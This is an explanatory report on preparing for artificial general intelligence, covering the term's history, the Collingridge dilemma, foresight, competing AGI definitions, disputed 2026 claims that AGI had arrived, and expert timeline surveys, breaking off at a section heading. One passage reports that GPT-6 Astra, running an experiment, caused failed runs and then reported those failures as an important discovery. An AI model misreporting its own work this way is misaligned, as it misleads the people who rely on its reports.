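# Preparing for artificial general intelligence: definitions, timelines and foresight

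## Why people plan for artificial general intelligence before it exists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which does one kind of work, an AGI could also do work that nobody specifically designed it to do. Several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal. Researchers disagree about what would count as reaching it and whether it is a few years or many decades away.

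The usual reason given for planning for AGI before it exists is that institutions are slow. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of expert opinion on European AI policy, describes a "pacing problem" in which legislatures need several years to pass a law, and by then the technology has changed. A government that started work on the day AGI arrived would still be drafting laws years later. But a government that legislates too early may regulate a technology that then takes another form. Much of the work of preparing for AGI is trying to avoid both mistakes.

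### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. This technology would build products molecule by molecule, using machines that can copy themselves. Gubrud feared that such manufacturing, or an arms industry run by AI without human workers, would start an arms race that nobody could stop. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can fill almost any role in industry or the armed forces that would otherwise require a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious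 or resemble a brain. People tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, which Gubrud thought had always limited how fast a country could arm.

The same paper contains an early version of the case for preparing in advance. Gubrud argued that states at peace could agree on limits and inspections much more easily than states already racing each other. But only public fear of war creates a demand for arms control, and that fear is weakest in the calm years when an agreement would be easiest to reach. Both the argument and this obstacle apply to AGI with little change.

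The name came into general use separately, through a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. Goertzel preferred the new name to "strong AI", partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also admitted that "general" was a poor fit, since every real system is better at some problems than at others.

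Unlike Gubrud, the book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that would learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. A machine could take over a great deal of human work without learning anything new on the job, so a system could fit one description but not the other. Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read like a neutral research goal, although it was part of a warning in 1997.

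### What AI can do in December 2026

Gubrud expected AI to evolve "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", and it roughly has. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it equals human experts at many tasks and falls well behind them at others. Mollick's standard covers only intellectual work at a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs.

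AI still falls short of human workers at whole jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard for an employee on any of them. A few weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that two slightly older models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, led on Epoch's tasks, scoring 65% on average. In a trial before that, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher took from his own job, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that standard benchmarks make AI look more capable because their designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

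### The Collingridge dilemma

One reason to plan for AGI before it exists is that waiting to respond until a technology's effects are visible tends to fail. David Collingridge, a professor at Aston University in England, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) sets out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms are and can still change the technology. Often one of these conditions is missing. In the early years change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

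Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. These effects are now well known, but change is difficult. Collingridge argued that change becomes difficult because technologies come to depend on one another. Replacing the petrol engine, for example, also means replacing filling stations, refineries and repair shops. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct control.

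The easy period can be very short for software. In November 2019, OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator. Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that within an hour anyone with an internet connection could use it on a free website.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects in its early years, and advised people to make decisions in which mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society never relies on a single one, and making experts less dogmatic.

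Croy objected that making a design easy to correct costs money, so someone has to decide how much to spend on it. Suppose a reversible design costs an extra $5 million, and a serious mistake would cost $10 million to fix with that design and $100 million without it. The reversible design saves $90 million if the mistake happens, so it is worth paying for when the chance of the mistake is above 5/90, or about 6%. A planner who can say nothing about that chance cannot make the choice. Croy's answer is that prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could not predict every effect of electric cars, but they could predict far more about them than anyone in 1908 could about the first cars.

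Croy is right about this. Planners in 2026 are better placed than those in 1908 because they can study systems that already do part of what an AGI would do. Even a forecast that is wrong in detail can help them decide how much flexibility to keep in their plans. However, they may not always be able to correct mistakes later. Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, argues that the initial conditions for AGI will determine whether a later superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, benefits humanity. If so, later decisions will matter little compared with early ones. That is a large claim about systems nobody has seen, and critics of early planning have serious objections to acting on such claims.

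### Forecasts and foresight

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to a stated event. For example, it might give a 30% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system can do a given list of office jobs as well as the people who do them now. After 2030, anyone can check whether this happened. Foresight is the organised exploration of several possible futures to make better decisions now. A labour ministry might ask what it would wish it had done if such systems came in 2028, came in 2045, or were controlled by a single company, and then look for measures that would help in every case. This exercise was worth doing if it improved the ministry's decisions, even though nobody can mark it right or wrong afterwards.

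Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, distinguishes prediction from foresight by the kind of problem each suits. When people understand the parts of a system and how they interact, they can sometimes predict one likely outcome. When several very different outcomes remain possible, as with climate change or geopolitics, they need foresight, which includes discussing which outcomes would be desirable. Pérez-Ortiz also objects that predictions present the future as fixed and so leave little room to shape it. This objection is fairer to a single confident date than to a forecast that spreads its probability over many years, and Pérez-Ortiz counts prediction markets, where people bet on future events, among the tools of foresight. The paper also raises a more troubling problem, which is that forecasts can fulfil themselves. A company that convinces investors that AGI is three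 years away may raise the money that brings it closer.

Most forecasts of AGI are timelines, which give a probability for each of a range of dates. A cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened by a given date, so it never falls as the date moves later. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 75% by 2045 has a median of 2033, but still sees a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045 or never.

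### Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

Forecasts and scenarios are of little use if no one can act on them. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines anticipatory governance as a broad capacity across society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three components are foresight, engagement and integration. Engagement brings the public into the discussion. Integration has in practice meant placing social scientists and humanities scholars in laboratories, so that researchers consider the social side of their work as they do it.

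The idea developed around nanotechnology, the subject of the conference for which Gubrud wrote. Guston's article answers critics who complained that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that people working on governance so close to the scientists would share their hubris. The first complaint applies at least as well to AGI. The practical record is also thin. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) observes that projects on self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration produced one-off exercises in public participation but no complete system of governance.

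Anticipatory governance contributed to a broader framework called responsible innovation. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) describe how they developed it, partly through a British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The framework has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. It could be applied to an AI company that plans to hand most of its research over to AI systems.

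- **Anticipation** means that the company works through what might follow, including effects that it does not intend, without pretending to predict which will occur.
- **Reflexivity** means that its staff examine their own motives and assumptions, such as the belief that a rival will do the same thing anyway.
- **Inclusion** means that people outside the company, among them those whose jobs or safety are at stake, have a say.
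- **Responsiveness** means that the company can change its plan in light of what it learns, and does.

Responsiveness is the hardest of these to fake, because it requires a willingness to give something up. When Brundage assessed the AI field against the four dimensions in 2019, he found anticipation underdeveloped, reflexivity too low, inclusion narrow and responsiveness minimal. AI governance has grown a great deal since then, so his assessment is best read as a baseline. Inclusion still looks weak. The experts whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 thought greater citizen participation in AI governance was desirable but less likely to happen than other measures. Genus and Stirling argue, more fundamentally, that work on responsible innovation often neglects power. It can become a discussion of how to carry out a plan that powerful organisations have already chosen, when the public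 might have preferred a different one.

Pérez-Ortiz applies these concerns to the study of the future and calls the approach responsible foresight, meaning foresight that also addresses whose interests count, who takes part and who is accountable for the result. The paper is about policymaking in general and discusses AI mainly as a tool for policymakers, but its principles suit AGI well. They include fairness between present and future generations, precaution about uncertain dangers, participation by marginalised groups, public scrutiny of the process, sound data and regular revision as new evidence comes in. These principles can conflict. For example, wide participation takes time, and a government that expects AGI within three years may feel that it doesn't have enough.

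### The order of the work

Preparation begins with a definition, because nobody can check a forecast of when AGI will arrive without knowing what counts as AGI. A planner can then compare surveys of experts with forecasts based on measured trends in AI progress, and look at how earlier forecasts turned out. The forecasts will still disagree, so scenarios and rehearsals help people work out what they would do in each case and decide which steps to take now and which to leave until there is more evidence. Leaving a step until later is safe only if someone has decided in advance which warning signs will trigger it. Someone also has to watch for those signs and have the authority to act on them, so the last task is to divide responsibility among companies, governments and international bodies.

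## Choosing a definition that can be checked

People who think AGI has arrived and people who think it is decades away often cite the same evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts published definitions by the achievement each requires: doing tasks well, replacing paid labour, reaching a level on a scale, matching a human profile of mental abilities, or learning new skills efficiently. A system can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another, so two people can agree about everything it does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

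Whoever defines AGI also determines when someone can announce that it has arrived. Such an announcement can move share prices, prompt regulation or, under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, affect commercial rights.

### Defining AGI by the work it can do

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns something governments already care about, but it is hard to apply because "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose AI outperformed people only in well-paid office jobs that made up 30% of all jobs and 55% of all wages. That would be most economically valuable work if measured by wages, but not if measured by the number of jobs. The charter also sets no cost limit, so outperforming an accountant would count even if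 the system cost ten times the accountant's salary.

Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do "every task" without human help, and do it better and at lower cost than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when it is possible to build machines that outperform people, again at lower cost, in "any occupation". Both milestones concern what machines could do, whether or not employers use them, and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

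These milestones do include cost, but the words "every" and "any" make them very hard to meet. Machines that could do 9,990 out of 10,000 tasks would not reach HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, so wording alone can evidently move an answer by decades.

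The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, uses a numerical test instead. AI must do 90% of non-physical tasks as well as professionals at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the human cost. This is much easier to check, although someone still has to decide which tasks to count. Under the cost limit, an AI could charge $2,000 for a task that a professional does for $400, and few employers would pay that. So the test measures what AI can do and is a poor guide to when people will lose jobs. It also excludes all physical work, including nursing and building.

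Checking any of these definitions means giving AI real work and having people judge it, which is slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on one attempt, the Remote Labor Index. AI agents receive freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. Even a score of 100% would cover only work that freelancers can deliver online, and most of the economy consists of other work.

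### Defining AGI by mental abilities

Another approach is to test the abilities that work draws on. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It measures ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on which test results tend to rise and fall together. To do this, it adapts tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models this way.

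| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

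These scores are from 2025. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the 57% score is useful as a worked example but not as a measure of AI in December 2026.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, despite knowing many facts from its training, because storage means keeping new information from recent experience. One test is whether a system remembers a user's correction and keeps applying it without a reminder. A new employee does this from the first day. This ability is also close to the kind of learning expected of an AGI in Goertzel's book.

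The definition leaves out physical skills and the specialist knowledge of particular occupations. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not predict automation. A system could score 100% and be a poor tax lawyer, while another with no long-term memory could take over much of a tax lawyer's work. They describe the tasks rather than publish a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system by hand with the best materials available. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two testers may reach different totals.

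Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that earlier tests, including this one, cover only part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. The lack of comparisons is important because a score of 57% does not mean that a system is 57% of the way to human level unless well-educated adults actually score 100%.

Their own proposal uses ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. A test then has three stages:

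1. Testers give the AI system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks vary in format and difficulty, developers have not seen them, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same access to tools.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

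The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Fewer than half of adults would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The actual share would be much larger because people who are good at one tend to be good at others.

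The method is not ready to use on all ten faculties, because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. It also deliberately leaves out what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, which are a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. A system could match people on all ten faculties and still be too unreliable or dangerous to employ.

### How one profile gives 57%, 24% or zero

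GPT-5's total of 57 is the sum of its ten ability scores (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). Adding the scores assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it often doesn't, because abilities depend on each other. For example, someone who cannot remember anything new will struggle to learn a job, no matter how good they are at mathematics.

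One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scored zero for memory storage. If a later version scored 3 out of 10 for memory storage and was otherwise unchanged, its total would rise from 57% to 60%, which looks like minor progress, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. Both figures are correct, and which is more useful depends on the work. Memory hardly matters to someone who translates short documents, but a project manager cannot work without it.

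Fourati's measure combines many kinds of average. For a given exponent *p*, Fourati raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more. The overall figure is the average of the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1 (Fourati starts from a total one point higher than the published one), 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and 0% at both −0.5 and −1. Its overall figure is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

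A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the 16% is possible only because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. The choice of replacement greatly affects the result. With the ten published scores, a floor of one thousandth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 31%, one millionth gives 15%, and one billionth gives 8%. No memory test could distinguish these three levels, so the overall 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

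Fourati defends the measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since a different benchmark would have matched a different number. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, now lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2, but that doesn't show that GPT-6.2 has almost no weak spots.

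Fourati is right that an average can hide a total failure. A simpler remedy is to publish the whole profile and set a minimum for each ability that matters, for example 8 out of 10. Readers can then see which ability limits a system, without having to trust a formula.

### Grades, learning speed and automated research

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale. It grades general systems by how they compare with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The framework rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging. Aguilera Briones notes that Competent comes closest to what most people have meant by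 AGI.

A scale suits planners because they can attach different preparations to different grades. However, the framework does not list the tasks to use for grading, so two assessors who choose different tasks could place the same system a grade or two apart.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to every definition that counts skills. With enough training data, a developer can give a system almost any single skill, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly requires an AGI to be able to learn every skill that people can, with no more experience than people need.

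ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, puts the player into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes those who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat tougher than a typical player's performance. No test could cover every human skill, and this collection of small games leaves out conversation, long projects and other people.

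Some forecasters care mainly about when AI will begin to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones for this. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

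SAR ignores nearly all of the economy, which is reasonable for its purpose because an AI that could do AI research might soon lead to systems that can do everything else. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether an AI qualifies. A real company can use people and AI together, so it never has to make the choice in the definition, and only its managers know what they would choose. TED-AI is a far higher bar than the well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues, since it means beating the best physicist at physics and the best barrister at law. Someone who mistakes a TED-AI forecast for a forecast of AGI in the ordinary sense may expect AGI years too late.

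### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips on which it trained Astra, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make the claim false.

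*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that neither of them said what they meant by AGI, although OpenAI's charter defines it. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, therefore compared Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. Researchers have never agreed on a single test, and nobody had run all of the proposed ones on Astra. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

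The best evidence for the claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, but the result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize used two:

- The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7%.
- The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9%.

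Under the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7%, and the runs cost less.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, with all its built-in parts, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. The adapter seems fair here because it gives Astra something similar to human players' ability to remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down. ARC Prize also tried a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run its own code, but those results are not comparable with the human ones because the human players had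 no such tools.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI in this way. By November, it listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. AI can now learn unfamiliar games of this type with less trial and error than ordinary people.

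ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, although OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling it "the best model we've ever tested". ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It has now repeated that warning because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world mostly lacks. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the games measure adaptability, which is only one part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably rules out any single test.

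Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Its main example is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, who replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. In September he judged Astra by a different standard, a list from his bet with Miles Brundage, whose 2019 assessment of the AI field appeared in the previous section.

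The list has ten tasks, and the two men agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many people could do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Three call for a book, a screenplay and a scientific discovery good enough to win a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven would still need to do at least one of these to pass. Forrester is right that this is well above human level in the ordinary sense. But the list existed long before Astra, and the two men who wrote it had agreed on the pass mark in advance, which Huang and Brockman had not done.

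Supporters of the claim can also cite OpenAI's announcement, within days of the launch, that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. However, the AGI Society notes that a stronger, unreleased model found the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. A company's models can have impressive abilities between them without any one model having them all.

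The best evidence against the claim comes from Epoch AI's November test of ordinary work, in which Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the models that fell short of the employee standard. Hong gives it an average of 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a planner who looked only at benchmarks would have missed the difference.

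A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. In the October version of the test, Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs produced nothing, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A manager who received that report would have had to find the mistake and have the work redone. However, Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time and Epoch has partly automated it.

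The Epoch test covers only one small organisation. Epoch's standard for its employees may be too high for most educated adults to meet without training, so a capable graduate from outside might also have failed several of these tasks. The results are therefore better evidence about the economic definitions than about the cognitive ones.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. AI has not reached HLMI or FAOL, which require machines to do every task or occupation. OpenAI's charter and the LEAP test are less strict, but the results from freelance projects and from Epoch make it very unlikely that AI meets either. Judging AI against either cognitive definition would require new scores in all ten areas, and ARC-AGI-3 covers only one or two. One could reasonably argue that AI has reached Competent on the *Levels of AGI* scale, which is roughly equivalent to Forrester's "barely competent".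 The case that AGI has arrived is strongest under Chollet's approach, though Astra demonstrated efficient learning in only one kind of game.

Aguilera Briones carried out a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the method but proves little by itself. Its conclusion about learning efficiency, which cites a best 2025 competition score of 24% on Chollet's puzzles, has also quickly become outdated.

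A labour ministry should treat Huang's announcement as premature, because it is concerned with whole jobs and AI cannot yet do most of them unaided. A security agency worried about AI coping with unfamiliar situations has more reason to act as though something important has already happened.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that AGI becomes a vaguer target as it gets nearer. Loose definitions that did little harm in 2010 can therefore ruin a plan in 2026. Suppose one definition will be met five years after another. When both are about 40 years away, the gap hardly affects anyone's plans. When the earlier one is a year away, the choice of definition determines whether planners face an emergency or have time for a six-year programme of work.

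### What a usable definition has to settle

Few of the definitions above settle everything that a tester would need to know.

| Definition | Tasks | Human comparison | Cost limit | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | None | Not stated |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Not stated |
| LEAP | 90% of non-physical tasks | 90th-percentile professionals | Five times human cost | Depends on the forecast question |
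| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten abilities | Well-educated adult | None | Anyone, by hand |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unseen tests of ten faculties | Sample of adults with secondary education | None | Independent party |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | Median of people who finish each level | None, but costs published | ARC Prize |

The definition needs to name the tasks, but the exact test items should stay secret until the test so that developers cannot train for them. It also has to state whether a system must pass on average, on a given share of tasks or on every task. The example of GPT-5's memory shows how much this choice can change the result.

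"Human level" has to refer to particular people, because the median adult, the median professional and the best expert in the world differ greatly in ability. The people chosen for the comparison should work under the same conditions as the AI.

Any cost comparison between AI and people depends on how the human cost is measured. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted. It also calculated that running a brain on mains electricity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, about 19,000 times less. Wages are the sensible comparison for decisions about employment.

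Cost also depends on autonomy, which is how much a system can do without human help. Suppose a professional charges $400 for a piece of work. An AI attempts it for $60 and succeeds 30% of the time, and a person paid $50 an hour takes an hour to check each attempt. Getting a good result takes just over three attempts on average, at a total cost of about $367. The AI is cheaper than the professional, so it passes a cost test. If the definition requires it to work unsupervised, it fails badly, because 70% of its attempts are wrong.

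The definition should also state whether the test applies to a model alone or to the whole system, including its harness and tools. If it applies to a system, the same system should do all the tasks. Otherwise a company could combine the best results of several products, or of models that nobody outside the company can use.

Finally, someone has to judge whether a system meets the definition, and that person should not gain from the answer. After the launch of Astra, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. According to The Next Web, Astra's rate of hallucination, or making things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. The mathematics score that OpenAI reported for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%. The changes may have innocent explanations, but a government could not base a law on figures that change like this.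 Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who is allowed to change it.

A labour ministry might define artificial general intelligence by a test that the national audit office runs. One AI system on general sale, with its built-in tools, receives 200 office assignments that employers have supplied and its developer has never seen. It gets the same instructions and files as a newly hired professional and no other help. The system meets the definition if supervisors, without knowing which work is the AI's, rate its work on at least 180 assignments as at least as good as that of a median professional in the occupation, and if it costs no more than that professional's wages.

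The ministry could reasonably choose other numbers, and a health or defence ministry would need other assignments. If the ministry later changes any of them, it should publish the result as a new definition and keep judging old forecasts by the old one.

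## Reading surveys and expert panels on when AGI will arrive

Before using a published AGI date, a planner needs to know which milestone it refers to, who answered and when, what probability belongs to the date, and whether the answer assumes anything, such as that AGI will arrive at some point. The statement "experts expect AGI by 2047" leaves out most of this. It comes from the survey mentioned in the previous section, which AI researchers answered in October 2023. The average of their answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, every task) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL, every occupation), the 50% date was 2116.

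### The AI Impacts surveys

Both dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times under Katja Grace. The questions have stayed nearly the same, so the series is a good record of how researchers' opinions have changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three surveys.

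| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) first gave the 2022 figure as 2059. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the second and third surveys. The FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which is a reason to trust it less.

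AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. By then the answers were 21 months old. In the meantime, people kept citing the third survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts.

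According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team behind the third survey listed the people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. About 1,600 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The team offered them $50 each. The two earlier surveys had covered only two of the six venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new ones held similar opinions. The change in the sample therefore probably does not explain the 13-year shift.

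Each person answered one of two kinds of question about dates:

- **Fixed probabilities.** In how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI?
- **Fixed years.** What is the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?

These two ways of asking for the same belief produce very different answers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* When given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the median respondent put the 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. When given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 20-year gap comes from the form of the question rather than a difference between the two groups.

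### How thousands of answers become one curve

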